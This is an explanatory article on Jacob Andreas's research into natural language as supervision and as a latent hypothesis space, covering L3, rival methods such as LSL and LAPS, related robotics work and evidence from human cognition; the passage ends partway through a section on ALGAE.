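# Jacob Andreas on natural language as supervision and as a latent space for learning

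## Learning a task by finding a sentence that describes it

Jacob Andreas is a computer scientist at MIT who works on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. In *Learning the language of machine learning*, Zewe (2026) describes him as a newly tenured associate professor whose group builds systems that learn from human guidance and can explain in words what they have learned.

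Since 2017, Andreas has argued that machines learn better when ordinary language shapes what they learn. One way to do this is to use language as supervision. Supervision is the signal that corrects a system during training, in the simplest case a right answer attached to each example, and people can add descriptions or instructions to it. The finished system need not read or write any text. Andreas has also argued for latent language, which is text that a system infers for itself and uses as an intermediate step, even in a task that starts with a picture and ends with a yes or no. *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) contains both ideas and introduces a method called L3.

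The approach is motivated by the idea that how easily something can be put into words carries information about which distinctions people find useful in dealing with the world. It is easy to say "left of the circle" and awkward to say "the mean saturation of the first five pixels in the third column". Andreas (2018) argued in his doctoral dissertation, *Learning from Language*, that the right parts for building the functions a task requires are the ones people have words for, provided that a small set of reusable parts is enough to build those functions and that their structure mirrors the structure of the sentences describing them. The claim doesn't help with tasks that depend on distinctions like pixel saturation in the third column.

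### Why a handful of examples is not enough

A typical learning system is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training chooses weights that minimize a loss, which measures how far the system's outputs are from the right answers. This works well with a million examples but usually fails with five or ten, because a model flexible enough to learn the true rule can also learn many wrong rules that fit the same few examples. For instance, four pictures that all contain a blue shape near a yellow triangle may also all have something red in the top half. Learning a coincidence like this instead of the true rule is called overfitting.

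Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a handful of examples after training on many related tasks. The earlier tasks or the designer must supply the structure that the examples cannot.

In program synthesis, a designer supplies a formal language, and the system searches among short programs in it. One such language is regular expressions, which are patterns for matching and rewriting text. Few short programs fit even five examples, so one that does has a good chance of being right. But the designer must first define the language's basic operations. This is reasonable for editing strings but close to hopeless for vision, because no one can write by hand the operations for recognising a small dog.

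Multitask learning gets its structure from data. It divides the weights into a large shared set, η, and a small set, θ, for each task. Pretraining fits both on many tasks. For a new task, the system keeps η and fits only a new θ to the few examples. (Meta-learning, a close relative, trains a network to do this last fitting step.) No human has to design any operations, but θ is just a list of numbers, and nothing in the procedure makes it divide into pieces like "blue" and "near" that could be recombined later.

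Andreas and colleagues replaced θ with a sentence. Like a programming language, natural language is discrete and has rich ways of combining small parts into larger ones. It also has a rough bias towards short descriptions, since simple ideas tend to need fewer words. Unlike the meaning of a programming language, its meaning can be learned from data, because people have already written captions for huge numbers of pictures. However, a network that has learned what "near" means from captions will sometimes get it wrong, whereas a regular-expression engine executes its program without error.

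### The steps of L3

L3 begins with a collection of training tasks. Each task i has examples, made up of inputs x and correct outputs y, and also a description wᵢ in words. On these tasks the system trains an interpretation model, written f(x; η, w), which takes an input and a description and produces an output. Training looks for the shared weights that work best when f has the correct description in hand:

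η = arg min over η of Σᵢ Σⱼ L( f(xᵢⱼ; η, wᵢ), yᵢⱼ )

Here L is the loss, and the double sum runs over every example j of every task i. The formula has no θ to fit, because the description takes its place.

A new task then arrives with a few examples and no description. The weights η stay fixed, and the system looks for the string of words that makes f fit the new examples best:

w* = arg min over w of Σⱼ L( f(xⱼ; η, w), yⱼ )

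This search is difficult because gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in the direction that lowers the loss, does not apply to words, and f is too opaque for the algebraic shortcuts of program synthesis. L3 therefore trains a proposal model, q(w | examples), on the same described tasks but in the reverse direction, from examples to descriptions. The model estimates how probable each description is given a task's examples. For pictures, this amounts to captioning a whole set at once.

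To learn a new task, the system samples a fixed number of candidate descriptions from q, computes the loss of each under f, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It then applies f with that description to new inputs. It samples only ten candidates for pictures and a hundred for string editing.

In the image version, one network turns the description into a list of numbers and another does the same for the image. f then takes the dot product of the two lists and converts it into a probability that the image fits the description. In the string-editing version, f generates the transformed string letter by letter.

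The third application is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. The agent must learn a policy, a rule that chooses its next action from what it observes. Andreas and colleagues used a treasure hunt on small maps, with the treasure always buried at a fixed offset from some landmark, such as a heart. At the start, the agent has no examples on which to base instructions, so q generates plausible ones without them. The agent follows each instruction for several attempts, keeps the one that earned the highest average reward, and then fine-tunes the resulting policy.

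### An invented example, and a harder one

The following numbers are invented. A learner receives four images, all positive examples of an unknown concept, and q proposes two descriptions. For a positive image, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that f assigns to it, so a score near 1 adds almost nothing to the loss and a score near 0 adds a lot. The last row adds a candidate that q did not propose.

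| Description | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a blue shape near a yellow triangle | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| a blue square | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.12 |
| a shape | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Of the two proposed descriptions, "a blue square" fits the first and third images but fails badly on the others, so L3 keeps the one that mentions a triangle and uses it to classify a fifth image.

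The selection rule would have chosen "a shape" over both other descriptions, because it uses only the loss and the examples include no negatives to count against a description that fits everything. "A shape" is true of all four images and of every other image in the collection, so a classifier built on it would accept every image. In the paper's picture test, the held-out image matches the concept half the time, so this classifier would do no better than guessing. A bias towards short descriptions wouldn't help, since "a shape" is the shortest of the three.

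Only the proposal model prevents the search from returning a vacuous sentence such as "a shape". The captions in the picture dataset all describe a spatial relation between two objects and average twelve words, so a model trained on them is unlikely ever to produce such a sentence. This safeguard therefore depends on how the training captions were written. Looser captions would weaken it, and a longer search might too, because it gives an improbable but vacuous sentence more chances to turn up.

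This weakness arises only when learning from positive examples alone. In string editing, f must produce the exact output, and a vague rule doesn't help it do that. Some human annotators for that task wrote descriptions like "I have no idea", which would have a high loss. An agent hunting for treasure with an empty instruction digs in the wrong place and collects no reward.

### What the sentence is supposed to contribute

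Andreas and colleagues make several claims about the method, which are easy to confuse because they all depend on a single sentence describing the task.

The most prominent expected benefit is compositional generalization, the handling of new combinations of familiar parts. If every decision has to pass through a description (a language bottleneck), a system that has learned "blue", "triangle" and "near" in separate tasks can already express a combination of them it has never seen. This benefit should show up in accuracy on concepts that were absent from pretraining.

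Searching over sentences should also help a learner explore in fewer attempts, though the final policy can be no better than one learned more slowly. Random actions, or random changes to a network's weights, mostly produce aimless behaviour. Random sentences from q produce policies such as walking to the square beside the heart and digging there, which may be wrong but is plausible.

According to the paper's introduction, descriptions also make the inferred patterns easier to understand and give a useful signal for debugging when the system goes wrong. The conclusion has no separate heading for legibility and ends with the broader statement that language can help learning.

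Success on one of these counts does not imply success on the others. L3 selects a description by its loss, and f processes it as a list of numbers, so L3 will select a false sentence that steers f towards correct answers over a true one that does not. Good accuracy therefore cannot show that a person who reads the sentence knows what the system will do, and the truth of the inferred sentences has to be checked separately. L3 beat the paper's baselines on pictures, strings and treasure maps, but the scores alone do not show which property of the sentences caused the improvement.

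### The analogy with people

In *Toward Natural Language Supervision*, a talk at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Andreas (2023) introduced the subject with an experiment on people. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, studied how people reorient themselves after becoming disoriented. An adult stood in a small rectangular chamber with white walls and identical panels in its corners, and watched an experimenter hide a ring of keys in one corner. The adult then turned around at least ten times with eyes closed, opened them, and tried to point to the keys.

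In an all-white room, the shape of the walls narrows the choice to two corners that look alike, the correct one and the one diagonally opposite. If one short wall is blue, its colour distinguishes them. Earlier experiments had found that rats, and children between 18 and 24 months old, reorient by shape alone and search both corners equally, even when distinctive features distinguish the two. Adults in that case go to the correct corner.

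The 1999 study kept adults' language occupied during the task by having sixteen students "shadow" a recording of newspaper articles, repeating it aloud as they heard it. They still favoured the two corners that fitted the shape of the room, but they no longer used the blue wall to choose between them. Without shadowing, the same students found the keys with high accuracy.

To test whether any distraction would have the same effect as shadowing, the researchers had another sixteen students clap back a constantly changing rhythm, which a separate test of visual search showed to be at least as demanding. The clappers did somewhat worse than when they were undisturbed, but they mostly found the correct corner. In a further experiment the target was directly behind a coloured wall, so colour alone was enough to find it, and about 92 per cent of the shadowers chose correctly. Shadowers could therefore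 notice and remember the colour, but in the earlier task they could not combine it with left and right. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues proposed that a phrase like "left of the blue wall" combines them, because grammar can join words whose meanings come from different mental systems.

That is close to the claim about how L3 generalizes, applied to a person in a room. Andreas and colleagues note that the treasure hunt resembles a task from a later study of hidden objects by Hermer-Vazquez, Moffet and Munkholm.

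The strong form of this result has not held up. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, repeated the experiment with nineteen students and found that shadowing did harm performance, though the shadowers still used the blue wall more often than chance would predict. The original instructions had told people only to notice "something happening". When Ratliff and Newcombe told another nineteen students that they would have to find a hidden object, and gave them one practice trial, shadowing made no significant difference. A visual imagery task with almost no linguistic content disrupted reorientation more than shadowing did. They also cite work showing that chicks, pigeons, fish and monkeys, which have no language, can combine shape with landmarks. Language seems to be one of several aids to reorientation. This is compatible with Andreas's analogy,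 which requires only that language help learning, not that learning be impossible without it.

Newer evidence bears more directly on L3. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage. Both performed at or near chance on several grammar tests and could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". The researchers showed them pairs of number lists, such as 5 7 becoming 7 5 7, and asked them to work out the rule and apply it to a new list. One man solved 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from healthy people of his age. Michalowski (2026), in *Separating logic and language*, adds that the patients could use gestures or a sketch to convey the rules they had found. In brain scans of healthy adults, the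 areas that process language responded weakly to this kind of rule-finding, and their response to deductive problems did not vary significantly with difficulty.

None of this refutes the reorientation study, because Kean and colleagues did not test their patients on the blue-wall task. But they distrust verbal-interference experiments in general. They ask for a control task of matched difficulty and for proof that the verbal task reliably impairs performance more, and the 1999 study made a fair attempt at both. They also object that repeating speech may occupy the brain areas for hearing and articulation more than those for words and grammar, an objection that is harder to answer.

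The number puzzles, however, are nearly the same as L3's string-editing task, in that both require inferring a rule from a few inputs and outputs. Two men with almost no usable grammar did well on the puzzles, which is evidence against the idea that adults find rules by searching for a sentence that fits. Kean and colleagues think the most promising alternative is a mental code of small symbolic programs over concepts, which is closer to program synthesis than to English.

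Their result does not bear on the other half of the analogy. Both men lost their language in their forties, after decades of using it. Kean and colleagues state that their work does not address the part language may play in acquiring logical concepts, and they accept that it can help people learn some of them. With language as supervision, it is fair to say that language shapes the learner early on and the learner can later manage without it.

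## Does the sentence itself improve generalization?

L3 could beat systems that learn without language for two reasons. Learning to connect pictures with captions may improve its internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts its inputs, so that they capture colours, shapes and relations more clearly. If that explains the whole advantage, L3 could stop using sentences after training and do just as well, and language as supervision would be enough. Basing its decisions on a sentence may itself help, because it limits L3 to rules that words can express. The case for latent language depends on this second effect producing at least some of the advantage.

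Andreas and colleagues built a baseline to separate these explanations. They started from Meta, a system that uses no language. It averages the representations of the example images and compares the average with the representation of a new image. The baseline, Meta+Joint, is also trained to predict each task's description during pretraining, but the researchers discard the description predictor before giving it a new task. If better representations were the whole explanation, Meta+Joint should do as well as L3.

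### L3's results

The picture experiment had 9,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks, and used ShapeWorld, a collection of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes with computer-generated captions. The string-editing experiment had 3,000 training tasks and 500 test tasks. Each task showed five words changed by a hidden rule, and the learner had to change a sixth word in the same way, with every letter correct. Crowdworkers wrote the descriptions for these tasks, but only after correctly changing a sixth word themselves.

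The table gives accuracy in per cent. The Multitask approach fits a separate set of numbers, θ, to each task. Researchers use the validation tasks for checks during development. Half of these tasks involve concepts that appeared in pretraining, and half involve new ones.

| System | Pictures, familiar concepts (validation) | Pictures, new concepts (validation) | Pictures (test) | Strings (test) |
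|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | 64 | 49 | 59 | 50 |
| Meta | 63 | 62 | 64 | 62 |
| Meta+Joint | 63 | 69 | 64 | 59 |
| L3 | 70 | 72 | 70 | 76 |
| L3 given the true description | 77 | 80 | 78 | not reported |

On the test tasks, L3 beat Meta+Joint by six points on pictures and seventeen on strings. Predicting descriptions during pretraining gave Meta+Joint no advantage over Meta on pictures. On strings, it made training converge much faster, but the final score was slightly lower. Andreas and colleagues took this as evidence that language is more useful as a space of hypotheses than as an extra training signal.

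The validation scores fit that reading less well. If a language bottleneck helps by recombining familiar parts, L3's lead over Meta+Joint should be larger on new concepts than on familiar ones. The lead was seven points on familiar concepts and three on new ones, and with about 500 tasks in each half, three points could easily be chance. Meta+Joint beat Meta by seven points on new concepts without using a sentence to make its decisions. So the training signal alone was enough to get most of the ten-point gain from Meta to L3 on new concepts.

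In the last row, giving L3 the true description raises test accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, so its imperfect search for sentences accounts for about eight points of the error. The remaining errors occur even with a correct sentence, which means the interpretation model often misapplies it.

The treasure hunt experiment used 250 training tasks and 50 test tasks, and tracked reward over time, up to a maximum of 3. L3 spent its first 1,000 attempts trying out 100 instructions, about ten times each, and earned little. Its reward rose sharply once it settled on the best instruction, immediately passing the Multitask agent's. The reward was still imperfect when fine-tuning began, which led Andreas and colleagues to suspect that the interpretation model had overfitted to its training maps. Fine-tuning then raised the reward further. Since fine-tuning changes the network's weights, the later part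 of the reward curve shows that the instruction was a good starting point, but is only weak evidence of how good a policy the instruction defines by itself.

The only baselines in this experiment were Multitask and an agent that learned each task from scratch. No agent learned to predict descriptions and then worked without them. The curves therefore show that language made learning faster, but not whether the speedup came from the training signal or the bottleneck.

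### What the search adds

The best evidence for the bottleneck is a smaller comparison on the string-editing validation tasks. When L3 took a single description from its proposal model without checking alternatives, it solved 66 per cent of the tasks, the same as Meta. When it sampled 100 descriptions and kept the one that best fitted the five examples, it solved 80 per cent. The trained networks are the same in both cases, so better representations cannot explain the difference. The gain comes from testing many descriptions against the examples, which Meta cannot do because it has no explicit candidate rules.

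This also explains why L3 did better with the descriptions it inferred (80 per cent) than with the ones people had written (75 per cent). Some of the human descriptions were useless, but selection probably matters too. L3 keeps whichever of 100 sentences works best with its own interpretation model, while a crowdworker wrote one sentence without knowing how a network would process it.

Searching also helps when the descriptions are regular expressions instead of English. Andreas and colleagues trained a version on regular expressions, and it improved from 60 per cent with one sample to 76 per cent with 100. English kept a four-point lead. They tentatively suggest that the variety of the human descriptions may have helped the model learn how the rules differ and avoid overfitting to particular strings. The lead disappears when the regular expressions are known to be correct (88 per cent),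 or when the system searches among them with a program that executes each one exactly (90 per cent). Andreas and colleagues see no reason to avoid such a program where one exists. They do not report L3's result on pictures with a single description.

### Keeping the captions and dropping the sentence

Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, argue that L3's success on pictures came from its training signal. Their method, language-shaped learning (LSL), resembles Meta+Joint. One network represents the images, and the system classifies a new image by comparing it with the average of the examples. During training, a second network tries to generate the task's description from the averaged representation. The system minimizes

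total loss = classification loss + λ × description loss

where λ sets how much the descriptions count (20 for ShapeWorld). Errors in the description change the image network as well, which pushes it to represent whatever the words mention. After training, LSL discards the description generator.

Meta+Joint closely resembles LSL but performed badly. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its two separate image networks, one for the examples and one for the new image. Only the network for the examples learned to predict language, and the other overfitted. Since the classifier compares the outputs of the two networks, improving one was not enough. LSL uses a single network for both the examples and the new image.

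They tested LSL on a recreated ShapeWorld with 4,000 test tasks, and on photographs of birds. In each bird task, the system saw one picture of each of five species it had not trained on, and had to assign new pictures to the right species. It had trained on 100 other species, with 20 human-written captions for each.

| System | ShapeWorld (accuracy, %) | Birds (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 60.59 | 57.97 |
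| L3 | 66.60 | 53.96 |
| LSL | 67.29 | 61.24 |

On ShapeWorld, L3 and LSL are within the margin of error of each other, and the same was true when Mu and colleagues replaced the pretrained image network with two others trained from scratch. L3 and LSL both clearly beat Meta. Mu and colleagues' scores for both Meta and L3 are three to four points below the original ones, probably because they rewrote the code and regenerated the data. LSL also classifies up to 50 times faster than L3 because it doesn't have to generate and compare sentences. In their 2020 conference slides, Mu and colleagues ask whether the bottleneck has any benefit over the training signal and answer, "No, at least for the tasks explored here."

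L3 did worse on the bird task, falling four points below a system that uses no language, partly because training data was scarce. L3 must write its own descriptions of unfamiliar birds after seeing about 2,000 captions, and some of its descriptions were ungrammatical or false. Its performance depends on the quality of these descriptions, whereas LSL never has to rely on a sentence it has written. LSL gained little from having more than 20 captions per species, while L3 needed many more just to approach Meta.

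Mu and colleagues then altered the captions to find out what LSL was learning from them. Colour words alone, or captions without colour words, helped less than complete captions. Shuffling the words within each caption hurt performance on birds but made little difference on ShapeWorld, even though every ShapeWorld concept is a spatial relation. Mu and colleagues suggest that the model can often infer the relation from the shapes that keep appearing in the examples. Assigning captions to the wrong tasks hurt performance on ShapeWorld, but on birds LSL still did no worse than Meta.

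The ShapeWorld result counts against the claim that language teaches composition. Shuffling a caption keeps the words for the relevant colours and shapes but loses which object is to the left of which. If shuffled captions help nearly as much as intact ones, the captions are working mainly as lists of relevant features. Mu and colleagues accept that training on lists of attributes would probably bring similar gains. They prefer language because it is more natural for annotators, doesn't require deciding in advance which features matter, and is available in large amounts.

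The objection holds for classifying pictures. A repaired version of the original baseline matches L3, so there is little reason to run the search. The objection does not extend to string editing, which Mu and colleagues did not retest. Meta+Joint may have been a poor baseline there too, and a better one might score well above 59 per cent. That still would not explain the rise from 66 to 80 per cent, because both scores come from the same trained system. Mu and colleagues did not retest the exploration task either, a treasure hunt that never had a baseline of this kind.

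### The same dispute in robotics

Robotics researchers have since faced the same question with much larger models. Some robot policies generate a plan, the next subtask and the positions of objects as text before each movement. This text improves performance but slows the robot, so it would help if the text were needed only in training.

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, including Sergey Levine of the L3 team, tested this directly in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025). In a simulated benchmark with 90 household tasks, a policy with no such text succeeded in 67.4 per cent of trials, and one that wrote text before acting succeeded in 76.6 per cent. A third policy was trained with the text randomly left out of some examples so that it could act without writing any at test time, and it reached 76.4 per cent. On a real robot with more varied tasks, the corresponding figures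 were 50.5 per cent with no text, 77.5 per cent with text written before acting, and 60.4 per cent with text used only in training. Training on the text first and on actions afterwards raised that last figure to 69.4 per cent, still below the result for writing the text before acting.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks were so uniform that the policy could memorize what the text would have contained. They also gave some policies meaningless filler tokens in place of text, to see whether extra computation was enough. These policies performed worse than the one with no text, so the content of the text matters. But much of that text was not ordinary language, because it included the coordinates of objects and the gripper.

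The words themselves seem to matter more in *R³*, where Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason in free-form English and then give a short instruction to a separate policy that moved blocks on a table. On five types of task held out from training, this model succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 34 per cent for models that had seen the same kind of reasoning in training but gave their instructions without writing any, and 31.6 per cent for models with no exposure to reasoning. The reasoning model also had a round of reinforcement learning that the others lacked, which may explain some of the difference. When Wu and colleagues stopped that same model from reasoning, its average on the held-out tasks fell to 35.6 per cent, though this may be only because it had no practice at acting without writing first.

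A model can also be given text and make little use of it. In *ARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the part of a robot policy that chooses movements gave little weight to the ordinary plans and subtask labels it was trained on. The policy could bypass the text because most of its content was predictable from the camera image and the instruction. They rewrote the text to state why the next action was appropriate and what it should change. For one of their two models, they also added deliberately wrong explanations in training and penalized the model for still predicting the original action. That model's success rate on one benchmark rose from 17.8 to 45.0 per cent. A separate, much larger model wrote the explanations at test time, so its knowledge may account for part of the gain. L3's picture task avoids the bypass problem because the sentence is the classifier's only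 source of information about which concept to look for.

### Words against images and numbers

None of these comparisons shows that an intermediate step has to be in words. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) describes a robot system that writes text and predicts an image of the intended scene. The system succeeded in 69 per cent of real-world trials when it used only a written subtask, and in 67 per cent when it used only the predicted image. The complete system did far better than either reduced version, especially on long tasks.

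Another alternative is to let a language model reason in lists of numbers, which it feeds back into itself without converting them into words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that this allows more efficient parallel computation than writing one word after another, but in practice models have been hard to train to reason this way. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, trained small language models on the same mathematical solutions in both forms. When the solutions were short strings of equations, a model that wrote them out solved 61.9 per cent of a set of school problems, and the best numerical versions solved about 54 per cent. On harder problems with realistic solutions several hundred tokens long, the model that wrote out its solutions scored 52.8 per cent and the best numerical version 14.5 per cent.

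The comparison favours text somewhat, because the models had already learned from text and most of the numerical versions had to compress a long solution into 20 steps or fewer. But Yerram and colleagues also tried a version that merged only two tokens into each list of numbers, and it did no better. It tended to get the words right but the arithmetic wrong, losing a sign or a digit, and the rest of the solution then failed. Separate symbols seem to protect a long chain of steps from such errors.

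Those symbols need not form English sentences, and a formal notation can work better where a suitable one exists. On the same school problems, the model that learned from bare equations scored 61.9 per cent, while the one that learned from solutions explained in sentences scored 53.7 per cent. Correct regular expressions had similarly beaten English in string editing.

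## Language as supervision for skills, programs and relevant features

L3 describes a whole task in one sentence. One sentence is enough for a rule that changes the spelling of a word, but cooking an egg takes several steps, and some of them, such as finding the egg, also belong to other tasks. Andreas and his co-authors have used language to identify these reusable parts in an agent's behaviour, in computer programs and in what a robot observes.

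### Naming the steps of a task

The earliest of these systems predates L3. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) gave an agent a "sketch" of each training task, a short list of named subtasks. The sketches for making planks and making sticks both list "get wood" first, then a trip to the right crafting station. A sketch doesn't describe what wood looks like or how to get it, and in most tasks the agent earns a reward only when it finishes.

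Each name has its own small network, called a sub-policy, and every task whose sketch contains that name uses the same one. The agent follows the first sub-policy until it chooses a stop action, then moves on to the next. When the agent succeeds in making planks, training strengthens the actions it took under "get wood", and the agent can then use the improved sub-policy to make sticks. Training starts with short sketches and moves on to longer ones, because an agent that acts at random almost never completes a task with four or five steps.

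In a simplified game inspired by Minecraft, this agent completed 89 per cent of its tasks. A single network given the whole sketch as input completed 49 per cent, and a system that had to find its own subtasks completed 47 per cent. The researchers also held out two four-step tasks. Given sketches for these tasks but no further training, the modular agent succeeded 77 per cent of the time and the single network 1 per cent. Both had the same sketches, so the advantage came from attaching a separate behaviour to each name.

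The names are arbitrary. Replacing "get wood" with "symbol 7" throughout would change nothing, so the agent cannot use the similarity between "get wood" and "get iron", or act on a name it has never practised. Someone also has to write a sketch for every training task.

### Filling in missing instructions

*Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, 2021) used English instead of fixed symbols and needed far fewer annotations. Its method, (SL)³, learns from demonstrations in ALFRED, a set of simulated households where an agent sees camera images and chooses among 12 basic actions. Every demonstration has a goal, but in the main experiment only about 2,000 of 21,000 also had step-by-step instructions, and even those did not mark where one step ended and the next began.

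The trained agent is a latent language policy, which has two parts. An instructor, C, writes the next subtask in words, and an executor, E, turns those words into actions until it chooses to stop. Training them requires a way of cutting each demonstration into segments and a label, τ, for each segment. (SL)³ looks for cuts and labels that give a high value to

Π over segments [ C(τ | goal, earlier labels) × Π over actions E(action | τ, observations, earlier actions) × E(stop) ]

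The value is high when the instructor would plausibly have written these labels for this goal, and the executor would plausibly have responded with these actions. The method repeats three steps:

1. It keeps the labels fixed and finds the best places to cut. The executor depends only on the current label, so the best cuts for a long demonstration can build on the best cuts for its opening part, which avoids trying every combination.
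2. It keeps the cuts fixed and labels the segments that have no human instruction. A third network writes the most probable description, given the goal and the actions in this segment and the next.
3. It retrains all three networks on the newly cut and labelled demonstrations.

The first round has no trained executor, so a simple statistical model makes the initial cuts where it detects changes in the pattern of actions. The labelling network does the same job as L3's proposal model, but (SL)³ uses the network's best guess without testing alternatives against the executor.

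Sharma and colleagues measured how often the predicted actions for a subtask exactly matched the demonstration. The match rate was 56 per cent with a tenth of the annotations and 58 per cent with all of them. Training on the annotated tenth alone gave 52 per cent, so the inferred labels added only four points. Starting from random weights, instead of a language model pretrained on ordinary text, reduced the rate from 56 to 49 per cent. Sharma and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the loss of knowledge about plans found in text, such as the need to find a knife before slicing a tomato, which arbitrary symbols could not provide.

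Completing a whole task was much harder. By itself, (SL)³ completed none, largely because it could not navigate unfamiliar rooms. It completed 16.1 per cent with a navigation module from another system, HLSM, which completed 17.2 per cent on its own. With a planner that was given the layout in advance, (SL)³ completed 40.4 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues also tried replacing every walk with a single teleporting action, which cut the average demonstration from 50 actions to 9. (SL)³ then succeeded 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 53.6 per cent for a network that mapped goals directly to actions. Dividing a task into steps described in language therefore helped mainly when the sequence of actions was long.

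The instructor could sometimes put steps in a new order. In the training data, agents heated objects only after slicing them, but when the goal was to slice a heated apple, the instructor put the heating first. It was worse at judging what is physically possible. When the goal was to clean a bowl and then slice it, its plan included cutting the bowl with a knife.

### Choosing which functions to keep

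DreamCoder, a program synthesis system, builds a library of functions, which are reusable pieces of code. It alternates between searching for programs that solve its training tasks and looking for fragments of those programs that would make the whole collection shorter if they became functions. A good library makes later searches easier because solutions take fewer steps to write.

The shortest library is not always the most useful. Suppose DreamCoder has written a program that draws a large hexagon by repeatedly drawing a line three units long and turning. It might save a function that lets the number of sides vary but fixes their length at three units. A programmer would probably let the length vary too.

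Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, added descriptions to help with this choice. If "gon" appears in both "large six gon" and "small nine gon", a function that draws polygons of any size is probably useful. Their method, LAPS, learns a translation model that estimates the probability of each word given each function in a program. LAPS then favours functions that fit the words of a new description when searching for programs, and functions that correspond closely to single words when building the library. It can also assume that an unfamiliar word refers to a function seldom used in earlier solutions, a principle called mutual exclusivity.

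The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved. The string tasks come from L3's dataset, the graphics tasks require a program that reproduces a drawing, and the scene tasks involve questions about collections of objects or changes to them. Templates generated the training descriptions except in the row marked "human". For scenes, the systems trained first on tasks with short descriptions.

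| System | Strings | Graphics (mean of runs) | Graphics (best run) | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, no language | 33.4 | 42.64 | 49.55 | 67.8 |
| LAPS, language in search only | 52.2 | 52.93 | 92.79 | 95.6 |
| The same with mutual exclusivity | 57.0 | 80.18 | 86.49 | 96.5 |
| Full LAPS, language also in library choice | 54.6 | 81.98 | 98.19 | 95.6 |
| Full LAPS, human descriptions | 48.6 | not reported | 58.55 | 95.6 |
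| LAPS, no descriptions of the test tasks | 52.4 | not reported | 91.0 | 95.6 |

Language nearly doubled the mean score on graphics, but most of the increase came from better search. Using words to choose library functions added less than two points to the graphics mean and slightly lowered the score on strings. Better search also improves the library indirectly, because LAPS can only extract functions from programs it has already found. When Wong and colleagues tested the finished graphics libraries without descriptions, the same unguided search solved 62.16 per cent of tasks with the LAPS library and 41.44 per cent with DreamCoder's.

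The last row of the table is a strong result for language as supervision. After training with descriptions, LAPS solved 91 per cent of new drawing tasks without descriptions of them. However, the way the descriptions are used in training matters. A comparison system that fed them into its search network, without the translation model, solved an average of 23.20 per cent of graphics tasks, well below DreamCoder, which used no language.

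Human descriptions were much less effective on graphics. With crowdworkers' descriptions in training, the best run solved 58.55 per cent of tasks, compared with 98.19 per cent for synthetic language and 49.55 per cent for no language. The nine-point gain over no language is weak evidence, because it compares single best runs and results varied greatly between runs. The difficulty was in learning from varied wording. When LAPS was trained on templates and people described only the test drawings, the best run solved 89.20 per cent. Whoever wrote the templates also knew what parts the drawings were made of, which ordinary annotators don't, and those parts are much of what LAPS has to discover to build its library.

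*LILO* (2023) continues this work by naming and documenting the functions it extracts from code. The library includes the names and documentation, so readers can find out what a function is for.

### Selecting what a robot sees

A robot that has watched someone pick up an orange and hand it over cannot tell whether the task was to bring an orange, a fruit or any nearby object. It may also overfit to irrelevant details, such as a brush lying next to the orange. A state abstraction, a description of the situation that leaves out such details, makes overfitting less likely, but designing one by hand for every task is slow.

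In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) used a language model to select the relevant features. Their method, LGA, first converts the camera image into a list of objects and their properties. GPT-4 then classifies each kind of object or property as relevant or irrelevant to the instruction. Finally, LGA turns the selected items back into an image that shows only the relevant objects. The robot's policy learns to imitate demonstrations from these masked images and never receives the instruction itself.

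Peng and colleagues tested LGA in a simulated environment with 29 kinds of objects and 81 colours and textures. The 13 tasks included picking up "something to drink water out of" and sweeping a block without touching a pan. With 10 to 50 demonstrations, LGA succeeded more often than ordinary imitation learning, including a version that received the outlines of the objects as an extra input. It performed about as well as a system whose features 18 participants had chosen by hand, and took significantly less of their time.

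In another test, the robot was trained on scenes containing either a tomato or an apple, then had to respond to "Bring me a fruit" when both were present. LGA did better than a policy given the instruction directly, because GPT-4 had already identified which objects counted as fruit.

These simulated tests were easier than a real kitchen because the simulator supplied perfect outlines and correct names for every object. Peng and colleagues also trained Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, to bring fruit and to throw away a drink, using one demonstration of each. It completed both tasks consistently with new objects. Most failures occurred when the vision system detected an object but could not describe it well, so the language model had nothing useful to select. The method also assumes that the relevant features can be put into words and seen in a single scene. Relative position, for example,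 may be hard to capture this way.

### Finding a feature that the instruction left out

An instruction such as "bring me coffee" leaves out the need to keep the cup away from a laptop. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, pointed out that the right abstraction also depends on what a particular user cares about, which may be hard to describe in full. Andreas was not an author of that paper, but he co-developed a method that searches the user's demonstrations for missing features.

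Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, call this method ALGAE. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what someone values from how they behave. The robot assumes that the user is trying to maximize

reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is a measurable feature, such as the distance from the cup to the laptop, and each θ is its weight. Standard methods can estimate the weights from a few demonstrations if the right features are already on the list. ALGAE is designed for cases where one is missing.

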